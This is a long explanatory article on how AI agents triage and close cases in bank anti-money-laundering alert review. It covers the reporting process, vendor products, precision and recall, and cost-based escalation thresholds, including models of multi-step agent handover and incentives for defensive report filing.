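# Who decides what humans see when AI agents filter escalations

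## What does it mean for an agent to filter escalations?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in several steps and can use tools such as databases and web search. Organisations with more cases than their staff can read have begun to let agents decide which cases a person sees. A case is any item that might need human judgement, such as a flagged payment, a reported post or a command that a coding agent wants to run. Escalating a case means sending it to a human reviewer instead of closing it or acting on it automatically. A filter is whatever makes that choice, which may be a fixed rule, a statistical model or an agent. The escalation policy is the set of thresholds, instructions, limits and exceptions that the filter should apply.

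Filters like this are much older than language models. Banks have used them for decades because the law requires them to look for money laundering among far more transactions than anyone could read. A single bank alert passes through most of the important parts of such a filter.

### From a cash deposit to a report

Suppose a customer of a US bank deposits $3,000 in cash ten times within 15 days. Each deposit is well below $10,000, the amount above which the bank must report a cash transaction to the government. Splitting a larger sum to stay under that amount is a common money-laundering technique called structuring. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which writes the manual that US bank examiners use, gives almost exactly this pattern in *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* as an example of what a monitoring report can detect. (BSA stands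 for the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering.) The bank's software adds up the deposits and raises an alert because the total is above its limit.

A first-level reviewer opens the alert and compares it with what the bank knows about the customer. If the customer runs a market stall and the deposits are the takings, for example, the reviewer closes the alert as a false positive. If what the bank knows does not explain the deposits, the reviewer sends the alert to an investigator. Sanction Scanner's *AML Alert Investigation Workflow*, a software vendor's account of the usual process, describes this second review as two to eight hours of work on the transaction history, the customer's profile and the other parties to the payments.

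The investigator then recommends for or against a suspicious activity report (SAR), and a person or committee with authority over filing decides. In a small bank, one employee may do all of this. The bank must file if transactions totaling $5,000 or more give it reason to suspect laundering or an attempt to evade the reporting rules, or if they have no apparent lawful purpose and the bank can find no reasonable explanation for them. It does not have to establish that a crime took place. The report goes to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which makes it available to law enforcement. The bank is not allowed to tell the customer that the report exists.

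The filing deadline is 30 days, or 60 if the bank cannot identify a suspect. According to FFIEC, this period begins only when a review finds the activity suspicious, not when the software flags it. If somebody wrongly closes an alert at the first level, the period therefore normally never begins.

Software was acting alone in this sequence well before agents arrived. The monitoring system in effect closed every transaction it didn't flag, without anyone looking at it. FFIEC warns against a cash filter that flags only daily totals above $10,000, because it would miss the deposits just below that amount that structuring tends to produce. FFIEC also accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction.

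### Where the agent sits

Agents now mostly enter at the first-level review, between the alert and the investigator. How much the bank delegates to them varies by degree.

In the lightest form of filtering, the agent collects the transaction history and the customer's records, writes a summary, and leaves the decision to an analyst. Madhu Nadig, co-founder of the compliance-software company Flagright, said in an interview for PYMNTS's *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock* that this cuts an average investigation from about five minutes to perhaps one.

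At the next degree, the agent also recommends an outcome. Unit21's *How AI Agents for Financial Crime Run the Full Compliance Lifecycle* describes one vendor's design. Separate tasks run in parallel on each alert to check earlier alerts about the same customer, phone numbers or addresses shared with other accounts, patterns such as structuring or physically impossible travel, and news coverage. Another prompt combines the results into a draft narrative, and the agent recommends escalating the alert or closing it as a false positive. A human still has to act on the recommendation.

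In the strongest form of filtering, the agent closes the case itself. Unit21 lets customers turn this on for specific agents and alert queues. Nadig recommends it for low-risk alerts and says agents could clear a backlog of 100,000 of them in minutes.

An agent can also filter alerts without closing any. PYMNTS gives the example of a team that can investigate about 1,000 alerts a week while its systems generate several thousand. If an agent ranks the queue and the team works from the top, the ranking determines which alerts people read, even though the others may still be recorded as open.

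### Asking about its own action, or sorting other people's

People use the word "escalation" for two different situations. In the first, an agent stops to ask before doing something itself. For example, a coding agent tidying up a project asks the programmer for permission before deleting a folder it did not create. In the second, the agent sorts cases about what other people have done. For example, a moderation system on a social network scores reported posts, removes clear violations, leaves harmless posts up and sends doubtful ones to a moderator. Bank alert review is also of this second kind.

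The difference affects how mistakes arise and who notices them. When a coding agent decides whether to ask its user before acting, the same model produces both the action and the doubt about it. If the model has misunderstood the task, it may well be confident and not ask. But the programmer will often find out afterwards, for example because a folder is missing. Mistakes in sorting alerts are much harder to notice. If an agent wrongly closes an alert about a money launderer, the launderer will not complain, and the victims do not know that there was an alert. Launderers and spammers also have a strong incentive to learn what gets through, a problem that does not arise when an agent decides whether to ask before deleting a folder. So a good record at deciding when to interrupt a user is weak evidence that an agent would be good at picking laundering out of a bank's queue, and vice versa.

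Some systems do a bit of both. *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a paper from Hong Kong's banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), describes a large bank that wanted to stop shell companies from opening accounts. The bank's engine scores each application and marks it "pass", "reject" or "review". Only applications marked "review" go to a person. The engine is sorting applicants, but the applications it hands over are presumably those its own score left in doubt. The bank then used the reviewed cases to tune the engine.

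### Four outcomes, of which people see two

In either situation a case did or did not deserve a human's attention, and the filter did or did not escalate it.

| | Deserved escalation | Did not deserve escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated | Rightly escalated | False positive |
| Closed | Miss | Rightly closed |

Reviewers normally see only the upper row, the cases the filter escalated. If one of these is a false positive, the reviewer loses time on it and can report the mistake. A missed case gets the same label as the cases the filter was right to close, so the filter's own record is a poor guide to what it missed.

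The standard measures of a filter are precision and recall. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 alerts, 50 deserve a person's attention. An agent escalates 200 alerts, including 40 of those 50. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that deserved escalation, here 40 out of 200, or 20 percent. Recall is the share of deserving alerts that the agent escalated, here 40 out of 50, or 80 percent. The other ten are misses. The bank can calculate precision from its reviewers' notes. To calculate recall, it also needs to know how many of the 800 unescalated alerts deserved attention, which reviewers can't tell from the escalated files alone.

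Many filters give each case a score and escalate everything above a threshold. If the bank lowers the threshold, the agent might escalate 400 alerts and catch 48 of the 50. Recall rises to 96 percent and precision falls to 12 percent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much reviews and misses cost the bank. An agent that works from written instructions may have no explicit score, but an instruction such as "escalate if in doubt" still sets a vague threshold.

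Two complications affate almost every published figure. The first is deciding which alerts "deserved" escalation. FFIEC calls the decision to file a SAR "an inherently subjective judgment", and an investigator can be right to spend hours on a case and also right not to file. A bank that counts every alert without a SAR as a false positive will report lower precision than a bank that asks whether the alert was worth reviewing. The second is whether recall is measured over alerts or over all transactions. An agent that escalates every deserving alert has perfect recall over alerts, but it cannot recover a transaction that the monitoring software never flagged. McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime* cites Interpol for the estimate that the financial industry detects about 2 percent of global financial crime flows. That estimate is necessarily rough and reflects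 misses at every stage, including transactions that never became alerts.

### Who has a hand in the decision

Whether an investigator ever reads about those ten cash deposits depends on more parties than the agent.

- Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act and authorised the Treasury to administer it. As FinCEN (2026) sets out in a proposed rule on anti-money-laundering programmes, the Treasury delegated that authority to FinCEN, which writes the programme rules.
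- Examiners from the banking agencies check how a bank applies the rules. Under the FFIEC manual they should concentrate on whether the decision process works, and they look at individual filing decisions mainly as a way of testing it.
- Whoever holds the budget decides how many investigators there are. Examination procedures from FFIEC say that a bank should not fit the volume of alerts solely to the staff it already has.
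- The vendor supplies the agent and its ready-made tasks, and may also choose the language model. Unit21 runs document analysis on a model from the French company Mistral, may use Anthropic's Claude for other tasks, and swaps models when benchmark results shift.
- A policy writer, usually in the compliance department, sets thresholds and procedures. Changes to the monitoring system should generally have the approval of the bank's BSA compliance officer or senior management. With Flagright's product the bank uploads its written procedures and the software configures the agent from them.
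- The agent applies all this to a particular file. It can also reach back into the policy: Unit21 sells a second type of agent that studies past outcomes and proposes changes to the alert rules, such as raising a trigger from five transactions to six.

### How far banks had gone by late 2026

The banks that have spoken publicly about agents mostly describe using them to help prepare files. First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), which has $34.6 billion in assets, uses agents on sanctions alerts and on enhanced due diligence, the deeper checks that banks make on higher-risk customers. In *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*, a case study by the vendor Nasdaq Verafin, the bank's anti-money-laundering compliance officer, David Dawson, explains that it chose agents because investigators who gather information by hand from several systems begin from "variable starting points". The case study reports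 that agents halved the time spent on this work. Crosman (2026), in *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, reported that the bank claims the same saving for research on fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts.

FIS, which supplies core software to banks, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are building an agent that assembles the evidence for money-laundering investigations. BMO and Amalgamated Bank are among the first users, and a larger rollout was due in the second half of 2026. Jonathan Pelosi, Anthropic's head of financial services, told CFOtech US that "every decision stays with the investigator". The agent will also pick out the highest-risk cases for investigators to review, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic, FIS Developing Financial Crimes Agent* (2026). Both statements can be true, but if investigators run out of time before they reach the other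 cases, the agent has in effect filtered those cases out.

In Hong Kong, a regional bank in the HKMA paper already uses machine learning to prioritize alerts and plans to add investigation reports written by agents. A global bank in the same paper cut false positives by 60 percent after it replaced fixed rules with machine-learned risk scores, with analysts reviewing the results. According to the paper, the new system also found two to four times as much suspicious activity, which matters because a filter can always reduce false positives by escalating less.

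Automated decision-making is further along in sanctions and watchlist screening, which checks whether a name in a payment or customer file belongs to a listed person. This is a narrower question than whether a pattern of behaviour is suspicious. RegTech Analyst's *AI agents drive automation in financial crime compliance* reports that the investment firm Raymond James automated more than half of its screening alerts with agents from the vendor WorkFusion, and that another WorkFusion agent adjudicates payment alerts in real time at Valley National Bank.

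Public evidence on the automatic closure of alerts about behaviour comes mainly from companies that sell it. Unit21 claims more than 500,000 alert reviews and "up to 93%" fewer false positives. It does not say how many customers have switched automatic closure on, and the 93% is presumably the best result among them. McKinsey, a consultancy, recommends that people handle only the most complex exceptions, typically less than 15 to 20 percent of the total, while each person supervises 20 or more agents. This is a proposal for how banks should work and does not measure what they currently do.

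*Mind the gaps*, from another consultancy, KPMG, denies that banks can go that far and asserts that regulators will not accept AI as the final actor on a case. It relies on interviews with 20 compliance leaders at US banks in the first half of 2026, and KPMG sells the services of human investigators. An unnamed vice president at a large bank, quoted in the report, says that a human must make the final entry in the record of a SAR decision. This claim is narrower than KPMG's, because an alert that an agent closes at the first level never reaches a SAR decision. A bank could therefore meet the vice president's requirement while agents closed most of its alerts. KPMG also says that agents are eliminating 80 to 90 percent of false-positive alerts in sanctions screening, which is hard to reconcile with a human making the final decision on every case.

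Regulators' statements are less strict than KPMG suggests. The HKMA holds senior management and boards responsible wherever AI influences a decision, which makes them accountable for a closed alert but doesn't establish whether a person must read it. FINRA, which oversees US brokerages, came closer to requiring human review in a December 2025 report. Diagrid's *The 2026 Compliance Checklist for AI Agents in Banking* quotes the report as flagging agents that act "without human validation and approval" and naming human oversight among the controls, though such a warning still falls short of a ban.

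FinCEN wants to encourage banks to use AI monitoring tools. *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, says the rule proposed in April 2026 would count effective use of these tools in a bank's favour. FinCEN proposes that the final rule take effect 12 months after it is issued, so banks deciding in late 2026 how much to delegate were still under the old rules.

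## When is a case worth a human's time?

A review costs money whether or not the reviewer finds anything, while closing a case automatically costs money only if that was the wrong decision. To keep its total costs down, an organisation therefore has to weigh the cost of a review against the likelihood and cost of a mistake.

### The break-even threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the rule for the simplest situation, in which an agent makes one decision and can either act on it or ask a person. Let c_l be the labour cost of a review, c_w the larger cost of a wrong automatic decision, and p the probability that the agent's decision is right. If the agent escalates, the organisation pays c_l. If the agent acts alone, the organisation pays c_w with probability 1 − p, or (1 − p) × c_w on average. Escalating is cheaper when

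c_l < (1 − p) × c_w,

which rearranges to

p < 1 − c_l / c_w.

Suppose a review costs $50 and wrongly closing an alert costs $2,000. The ratio is 0.025, so the agent should escalate every alert with more than a 2.5 percent chance of being wrongly closed. Reviewing 1,000 alerts exactly at this threshold costs $50,000. Reviewers find that 975 are false positives, and catching the other 25 saves the bank $50,000. The bank breaks even although 97.5 percent of the reviews found nothing, and it comes out ahead on any alert that is more doubtful.

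The result depends heavily on c_w. The threshold falls to 90 percent if a miss costs $500 and rises to 99.75 percent if it costs $20,000. A bank can work out c_l from its payroll, but nobody has a good figure for the cost of one undetected launderer, and the cost to the bank may differ greatly from the cost to the public. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju acknowledge that their rule assumes costs are known and fixed.

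The rule also requires the true p, but an agent has only an estimate. If the estimate is always too high by an amount μ, the agent effectively lowers its threshold by μ. With a bias of 5 percentage points, the agent in the example closes alerts that it has as little as a 92.5 percent chance of getting right. Closing an alert at that level saves a $50 review but carries an expected loss of $150.

A smaller bias is enough to do damage in the other direction. If the agent underestimates its accuracy by 2.5 points, the effective threshold reaches 100 percent and the agent escalates every alert it isn't completely certain about, so it no longer filters anything. The bank could correct a constant bias by moving the threshold by the same amount, but language models' errors vary from task to task, and the thresholds they apply in practice often have little to do with the costs.

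### Rare crimes and false alarms

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose a bank processes one million transactions, of which 100 are suspicious. Its software flags 90 percent of the suspicious transactions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. That gives 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one in a hundred alerts is real.

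This software has a false-positive rate of 99 percent when measured as a share of alerts, as banks do, and 1 percent when measured as a share of innocent transactions, as statisticians do.

The bank can't tell from either number whether the reviews are worth paying for, because that depends on what a miss costs. At $50 each, the reviews cost about $504,000. If a miss costs $2,000, the 90 catches are worth $180,000 and the bank loses about $324,000. At $10,000 per miss, they are worth $900,000 and the bank comes out about $396,000 ahead. The reviews break even when a miss costs about $5,600.

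Better software lowers the cost of review much more than it lowers the false-positive rate. If the bank cuts the share of transactions it wrongly flags from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, it has about 1,090 alerts to review, at a cost of about $54,500. Its false-positive rate is still 92 percent, but if each miss costs $2,000, the catches are now worth more than three times what the reviews cost. A filter can therefore have a high false-positive rate without wasting people's time.

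### How good is the "90 to 95 percent" figure?

Vendors and consultants often repeat that 90 to 95 percent of money-laundering alerts are false positives. *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, Furst's 2017 guest post on the software vendor DataVisor's site, takes the range from a report by the accounting firm PwC. Sanction Scanner's *AI Powered Transaction Monitoring* attributes a figure of "more than 90%" to McKinsey and one of 85 to 90 percent in 2025 to the research firm Everest Group. Both articles rely on consultancies rather than on a count of alerts that an outsider could check.

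In the standard process that PwC (2019) describes, an investigator who does not consider an alert suspicious treats it as a false positive and does no further work on it. "False positive" therefore refers to a reviewer's conclusion and doesn't mean that anyone has established the customer's innocence.

In *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*, a study for the SWIFT Institute based on published material and 63 interviews, Redhead (2021) gives a wider range for the false-positive rate, 70 to 95 percent, and warns that the data are hard to collate. Redhead also says that 2 to 10 percent of alerts lead to a report. If every other alert were a false positive, the false-positive rate would be 90 to 98 percent, so Redhead's sources must have used more than one definition.

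The false-positive rate for alerts depends on what counts as success. In late 2017 the accounting firm EY (2018) asked compliance leaders, mostly responsible for European operations, what became of their alerts. The share that ended in a suspicious activity report (SAR) was 14 percent in retail banking, 6 percent in corporate banking, 1 percent in wealth management and 0.2 percent in markets businesses. Respondents in wealth management considered another 14 percent of their alerts worth investigating, although these did not lead to a SAR. The false-positive rate in wealth management is therefore 99 percent if only a SAR counts as success and 85 percent if a worthwhile investigation counts too.

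The familiar range thus fairly describes how many alerts ended without a report at many banks in the 2010s. But it doesn't show the large differences between business lines, and it is a poor measure of wasted work.

### From alerts to investigations

The most useful public count is in *Getting to Effectiveness*, from the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks. Nineteen member banks reported that in 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), roughly one for every 25 alerts. This ratio only approximates the share of alerts that lead to a SAR, because several alerts can contribute to one SAR and some SARs start with a tip from branch staff.

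Some of the banks also tracked how often law enforcement contacted them about a SAR, which happened for a median of 4 percent of SARs. If that rate held for all nineteen banks, law enforcement followed up on about 25,600 SARs, or one for every 625 alerts.

The banks employed over 14,000 people on this work and spent about $2.4 billion. That is $150 per alert, which overstates the cost of a review because the money also paid for the rest of their anti-money-laundering programmes. It is also about $94,000 for every SAR that brought an inquiry. Whether that is too much depends on what the inquiries achieved, which the banks rarely find out. According to American Banker's *Justice Department must say what it does with SARs, GAO says*, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that law enforcement agencies give even FinCEN only limited data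 on how they use the reports.

Inquiries to the bank are also a narrow measure of use, because investigators can search FinCEN's database without contacting anyone. In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, an average of 0.44 percent of currency transaction reports, the automatic reports on cash transactions above $10,000, led to an inquiry. GAO found that agencies had accessed about 5.4 percent of the reports filed from 2014 to 2023, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The two figures cover different banks and years, but they suggest that only a small part of use leads to an inquiry, and the same may well be true of SARs.

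The survey also gives a rough idea of what human judgement adds. SARs, which a person decides to file, were about nine times as likely to lead to inquiries as the automatic cash reports.

The people who receive suspicious activity reports are no more positive about the average report. In interviews for a 2017 study by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, current and former heads of the government units that receive these reports estimated that 80 to 90 percent had no operational value to active investigations. Hardy summarises the study in *Suspicious Activity Reports Rarely Provide “Operational Value” to Law Enforcement Investigations*. Redhead later wrote that less than 10 percent were of immediate use, but he was an associate fellow at RUSI, so the two estimates may not be independent. A report with no use today can also still matter when its subject turns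 up in a case three years later.

The number of reports has kept growing. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million SARs in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives 4.1 million for calendar 2025, including 2.2 million from banks, savings associations and credit unions. The two periods are only three months apart, which is too little to explain the gap, so the totals probably count different things.

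FinCEN's review also covers criminal investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Of those opened in fiscal 2025, 11.7 percent originated in a Bank Secrecy Act filing, usually a SAR, but 88.6 percent had at least one such filing about the main subject. So when a filing helps IRS investigators, it usually adds to a case that began in some other way.

Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks only the first of these figures can justify compulsory reporting, since investigators could get a warrant for the rest. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (2026), he estimates that the IRS opened 2,631 investigations in the year and that about 275 of them began with a bank report. That second number is slightly low, because it counts only investigations that began with a SAR. FinCEN's percentages give about 308 that began with any kind of report. The larger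 problem is that his title compares one agency's investigations with every report filed, although 464 agencies can search the database.

The two views imply very different values of c_w for someone setting a filter. If a SAR matters only when it starts an investigation, a typical miss does society very little harm. If it also matters as a record that investigators may search years later, many more misses do some harm, though each may do only a little.

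Sources also disagree about how much human time a case takes. FinCEN estimated 1.98 hours per SAR, while a Bank Policy Institute survey found an average of 21.41 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. The survey had fifteen respondents, all from an industry that wants lighter rules. But the official estimate leaves out the work of reviewing alerts and turning them into cases, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, a law-firm blog.

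Such a long process is a good reason to review in stages. At an assumed $50 an hour, 21 hours of work costs about $1,070. If missing a real case costs $2,000, the full process is worthwhile only for alerts with a better than even chance of being real. A first look that takes a few minutes is worthwhile even when that chance is well under 1 percent, so a false-positive rate that would be too expensive at the second stage is acceptable at the first. Even so, EY's respondents had 67 percent of their investigators on initial review and 22 percent on detailed investigation.

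The cost rule applies only to deciding whether to review a case. Once a reviewer has reason to suspect laundering, the law requires the bank to file a report, even if staying silent would save it money.

### The next case matters more than the average case

All the rates above are averages over everything a filter passed on. To set a threshold, a bank needs to know the marginal yield, which is what it would gain by escalating slightly more alerts or lose by escalating slightly fewer.

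The agent ranks the same 1,000 alerts, 50 of which deserve attention, from most to least suspicious. A review still costs $50 and a miss $2,000.

| Position in the ranking | Deserving alerts | Share deserving | Cost of reviews | Losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 40 | 20% | $10,000 | $80,000 |
| 201–400 | 8 | 4% | $10,000 | $16,000 |
| 401–1,000 | 2 | 0.3% | $30,000 | $4,000 |

The bank does best if it stops at or near the 400th alert. Reviewing every alert costs $50,000 and avoids losses of $100,000, and the average yield of 5 percent is twice the break-even rate of 2.5 percent. But the last 600 reviews cost $26,000 more than they save.

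Average precision can also make a filter look worse to a manager when the extra reviews are worth their cost. When the agent moved from 200 alerts to 400, precision fell from 20 to 12 percent, but the additional reviews cost $10,000 and avoided $16,000 of losses.

This is why we can't tell from the Bank Policy Institute's figures whether banks review too much. Banks could file one SAR per 25 alerts if the last million alerts yielded almost nothing, but also if the alerts they closed included many cases of laundering. The legal dollar limits for filing reports raise the same question. GAO reported in 2020 that if both limits had been twice as high, banks would have filed 21 percent fewer SARs in 2018 and 65 percent fewer currency transaction reports. The saving is easy to calculate, but the loss to investigators depends on how useful those particular reports are, and the usefulness of the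 average report is a poor guide to that.

Marginal yields are also the right basis for dividing staff between departments. In EY's figures, an alert in retail banking is 70 times as likely to end in a SAR as one in a markets business. That would favour moving reviewers to retail if a missed case cost the same in both, but a single missed case on a trading desk may involve far more money. A bank should move reviewers until another hour of review is worth about the same in both departments, even if their false-positive rates then differ widely.

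### When there are not enough reviewers

So far the bank could buy as many reviews as it wanted at $50 each, but most organisations have a fixed team, at least for the next few months. If the team can review only 100 of the 1,000 alerts, the best it can do is review the top 100, and the 97.5 percent threshold no longer has any effect.

Suppose the 100th alert has a 20 percent chance of deserving attention, and reviewing it avoids an expected loss of $400. Any alert that replaces it must be worth at least as much, so the real cost of a review is now $400, even though the bank still pays the reviewer $50. If we put $400 into the formula, the threshold becomes 80 percent. An alert with a 19 percent chance of being real goes unread, although reviewing it would be worth $380.

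Under these conditions, the threshold depends on how busy the team is. If the bank's software raises twice as many alerts next month, the threshold rises and this month's 100th alert would no longer reach anyone, though nothing about the customer has changed. The bank can also see from the gap between $400 and $50 how much it would gain from hiring. A bank that suppresses alerts to match its staff, as U.S. Bank did, no longer sees that gap.

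If the team reviews alerts in order of arrival, the shortage of review time causes delays. A team that receives 1,200 alerts a week and can review 1,000 builds a backlog of more than 10,000 in a year, and the most serious alerts wait as long as the trivial ones.

Even a team with enough capacity on average can build up a backlog, because alerts arrive unevenly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, a reviewer who is busy 80 percent of the time has an average of four cases on hand. At 95 percent, the average is 19. A manager who removes all the slack to save money therefore gets long delays well before cases exceed the team's capacity. These figures also assume, optimistically, that reviewers are as careful with the last case of the day as with the first.

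### Agents that work in several steps

An agent that investigates an alert or writes a program has many chances to ask for help, and it usually has more information later on. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) extends the cost rule to this situation. In the paper, a small language model hands over to a stronger one, but much of the reasoning also applies to handing over to a human reviewer.

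Let b be the current probability that the agent's finished answer will be right, and q the probability that the reviewer's answer would be. Handing over costs γ, a wrong final answer costs L, and each of the T − t remaining steps costs κ. If the agent hands over now, the expected cost is γ + (1 − q)L. If it carries on to the end, the expected cost is (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L. Handing over is cheaper when

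b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

At the last step, if the reviewer is always right, this rule is the same as the earlier one with different symbols. If the reviewer makes mistakes, the agent can keep a case at a lower level of confidence. When a review costs $50, an error costs $2,000 and the reviewer is right 95 percent of the time, the threshold is 92.5 percent. An agent that is 93 percent likely to be right should keep the case, because its errors would cost $140 on average, compared with $150 for the review and the reviewer's errors.

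Shaikh points out that the formula is flawed because it compares asking now with never asking, and ignores the option of working a little longer before deciding. Another step may settle the doubt with little extra work. In his simulation, an agent had 40 steps and started with a 60 percent chance of success. The formula set the first threshold at about 83 percent, so the agent handed over 62 percent of cases after one step. Shaikh then calculated the best policy, including the value of waiting. Its threshold stayed between 2 and 8 percent until the final step, when it jumped to 75 percent. With this policy, the agent handed over 40 percent of cases instead of 68 percent, and 96.0 percent of final answers were right instead of 93.4 percent, at a lower total cost.

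The advantage of waiting depends on the numbers Shaikh chose. When he made the penalty for each step ten times as large, the best policy was to hand over almost at once during the first half of the task. He has also run a first test on real coding models, but it used a constant threshold rather than the changing schedule.

Waiting also helps only if the agent's doubts help predict failure. Shaikh changed the simulation so that 30 percent of the failing cases produced the same signals as successful ones. Accuracy fell from 95.2 to 85.7 percent, and the agent asked for help less often.

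The model assumes that each extra step uses only computing time, but a real agent's next step might delete a folder or release a payment. The agent cannot take a step like that just to learn more. Before any irreversible step, it should weigh the burden of asking a human against the harm that a mistake would do.

### Cases where a person would change the decision

A review is valuable only if it can change the decision, and that is not always true of the cases the agent is least certain about. Suppose a bank investigates any alert with more than a 10 percent chance of being laundering. The agent gives one alert a 50 percent chance. A first-level reviewer with the same records might move the estimate to 40 or 60 percent, and the bank would investigate either way. The agent gives a second alert a 5 percent chance and would close it, but a reviewer who knows the local property market might recognise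 the price as absurd and send the alert on. That reviewer's time is better spent on the second alert, although the agent is much more certain about it.

In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) turn this into a measure called boundary regret. For each case, they estimate what the human might say and how the probabilities would change in response. A review is worth the improvement it brings if it changes the best decision, and nothing otherwise. Averaging this value over everything the human might say gives the expected value of asking, not counting the reviewer's time. They give a computer-checked proof that this average equals the standard value of information in decision theory.

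They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, using an image classifier and five radiologists' recorded readings for five conditions. They then varied how heavily false alarms and misses counted. When both counted equally, radiologists who added more to the classifier's predictions tended to be more valuable for decisions, with a correlation of about 0.48. When a false alarm counted five times as much as a miss, the relationship disappeared. Even among the 10 percent of cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most, the radiologist's reading would have left the decision unchanged 97 percent of the time. The readings were the same as before, but the decision threshold had moved to a level that the classifier's estimates rarely came near.

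Shah and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which images to send when radiologists could read only some of them. When misses and false alarms were weighted equally and radiologists read 10 percent of the images, ranking by boundary regret improved decisions by 0.088 points per case on the study's scoring scale, compared with 0.074 for ranking by uncertainty and 0.039 for choosing at random. When a miss was weighted five times as heavily as a false alarm, boundary regret gained 0.100 and uncertainty gained 0.077. A much simpler method, ranking cases by how close they were to the decision threshold set by those weights, gained 0.097. When false alarms were weighted more heavily, no method gained more than about 0.003, because few readings could change a decision.

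Most organisations should probably start with the simpler method, which needs only the agent's probabilities and the two error costs. Boundary regret also needs a model of what reviewers would say about each case. A bank would have to build that model from past reviews, nearly all of which would be of alerts that its filter had escalated.

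## Why do some filters pass on too much?

Weighing the burden of a review against the harm of a missed case only works if whoever sets the filter bears both. A US bank risks a fine, prosecution and bad press if it fails to report a money launderer, but if it reports an innocent customer, it loses only the few hours spent writing the report, and the customer can't complain because they never learn of it.

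In October 2004 William Fox, then the director of FinCEN, told a conference of bankers and lawyers that banks were increasingly engaging in "defensive filing" of suspicious activity reports (SARs), which he defined as reporting a transaction that "really is not suspicious" (Fox, 2004, *Remarks of William J. Fox*). He said they often did this because their lawyers or risk managers advised it.

Fox thought the banks' fear was justified. A federal prosecutor in Mississippi had just made one bank forfeit $40 million over missing and inaccurate SARs, and Fox worried about a trend towards criminal cases for what should be civil matters. When a bank was penalized, other banks usually learned only its name, the size of the penalty and a vague reason such as "failure to comply with anti-money laundering laws", so they couldn't tell what to do differently, except file more.

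He also blamed bank examiners. FinCEN kept hearing of examiners who judged a bank by how many SARs similar-sized banks had filed. This gives a bank below the average a reason to file more, which raises the average for the others, so filings can keep rising even without new fines.

Fox said there was "both empirical and anecdotal evidence" of defensive filing, but he gave no figures. He was not certain that it hurt investigations, because storage was cheap and he hoped software would separate the useful reports from the rest. He objected more firmly that weak reports dilute the value of the whole collection and put innocent people's transactions in a government database.

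### The boy who cried wolf, with numbers

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, worked out when a fear of fines makes reports less useful. His model has one bank, one government and one transaction:

1. The transaction is money laundering with probability α.
2. The bank can pay m to monitor it. Monitoring gives the bank a high or low signal of suspicion, which is right with probability δ.
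3. The bank can file a report at cost c. The government sees whether there is a report but not the signal behind it.
4. The government chooses an investigation effort I, which is the probability that it finds out the truth. This costs k × I². Prosecuting a launderer is worth ρ × h, where h is the harm done by laundering and ρ is the share of it that prosecution makes good.
5. If the government proves laundering and the bank filed no report, the bank pays a fine F. It pays nothing for reporting a legitimate transaction.

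Suppose there are 1,000 such transactions, 10 percent of them are laundering, and the signal is right 90 percent of the time. (The numbers here are invented, and real laundering is much rarer.)

| Bank's signal | Laundering | Legitimate | Share laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Low | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |

The government's best effort is I = q × ρh / 2k, where q is the probability of laundering given what the government knows. If a prosecution is worth $100,000 (ρh) and k is $50,000, then I = q.

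When the bank reports only the 180 high-signal transactions, the government investigates those with an effort of 50 percent and the rest with 1.2 percent. It prosecutes about 45 of the 100 launderers. When the bank reports all 1,000, the government can't use the reports to distinguish between transactions. Each has a 10 percent chance of being laundering as far as the government knows, so it investigates each with an effort of 10 percent. It then prosecutes 10 launderers, the same number as if the bank had reported nothing.

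In each case the government learns the truth about roughly 100 transactions, but with selective reports most of them are the right ones. The government also spends more with selective reports, about $2.3 million compared with $0.5 million, because thorough investigations are expensive in this model, but the 35 extra prosecutions are worth $3.5 million.

### Why a higher fine helps and then hurts

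Suppose a report costs the bank $50 and the bank has a transaction with a low signal. If it doesn't report the transaction, it pays the fine only if the transaction is laundering (a 1.2 percent chance) and the government finds out anyway (also 1.2 percent), which is about one chance in 6,700 overall. The bank stays silent if the fine is below about $336,000, and above that it is cheaper to report everything.

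The fine can also be too low. If monitoring costs $10 per transaction, a bank that monitors and reports high signals spends an average of $19 per transaction, including $9 for reports. This lowers its chance of a fine by about 0.11 percentage points, which is worth $19 only if the fine is at least about $17,300.

In general, the bank monitors and reports selectively when

(p × c + m) / (α × δ × I₀) ≤ F ≤ c / (q₀ × I₀),

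where p is the share of transactions with a high signal, q₀ is the probability of laundering after a low signal, and I₀ is the effort the government puts into unreported transactions.

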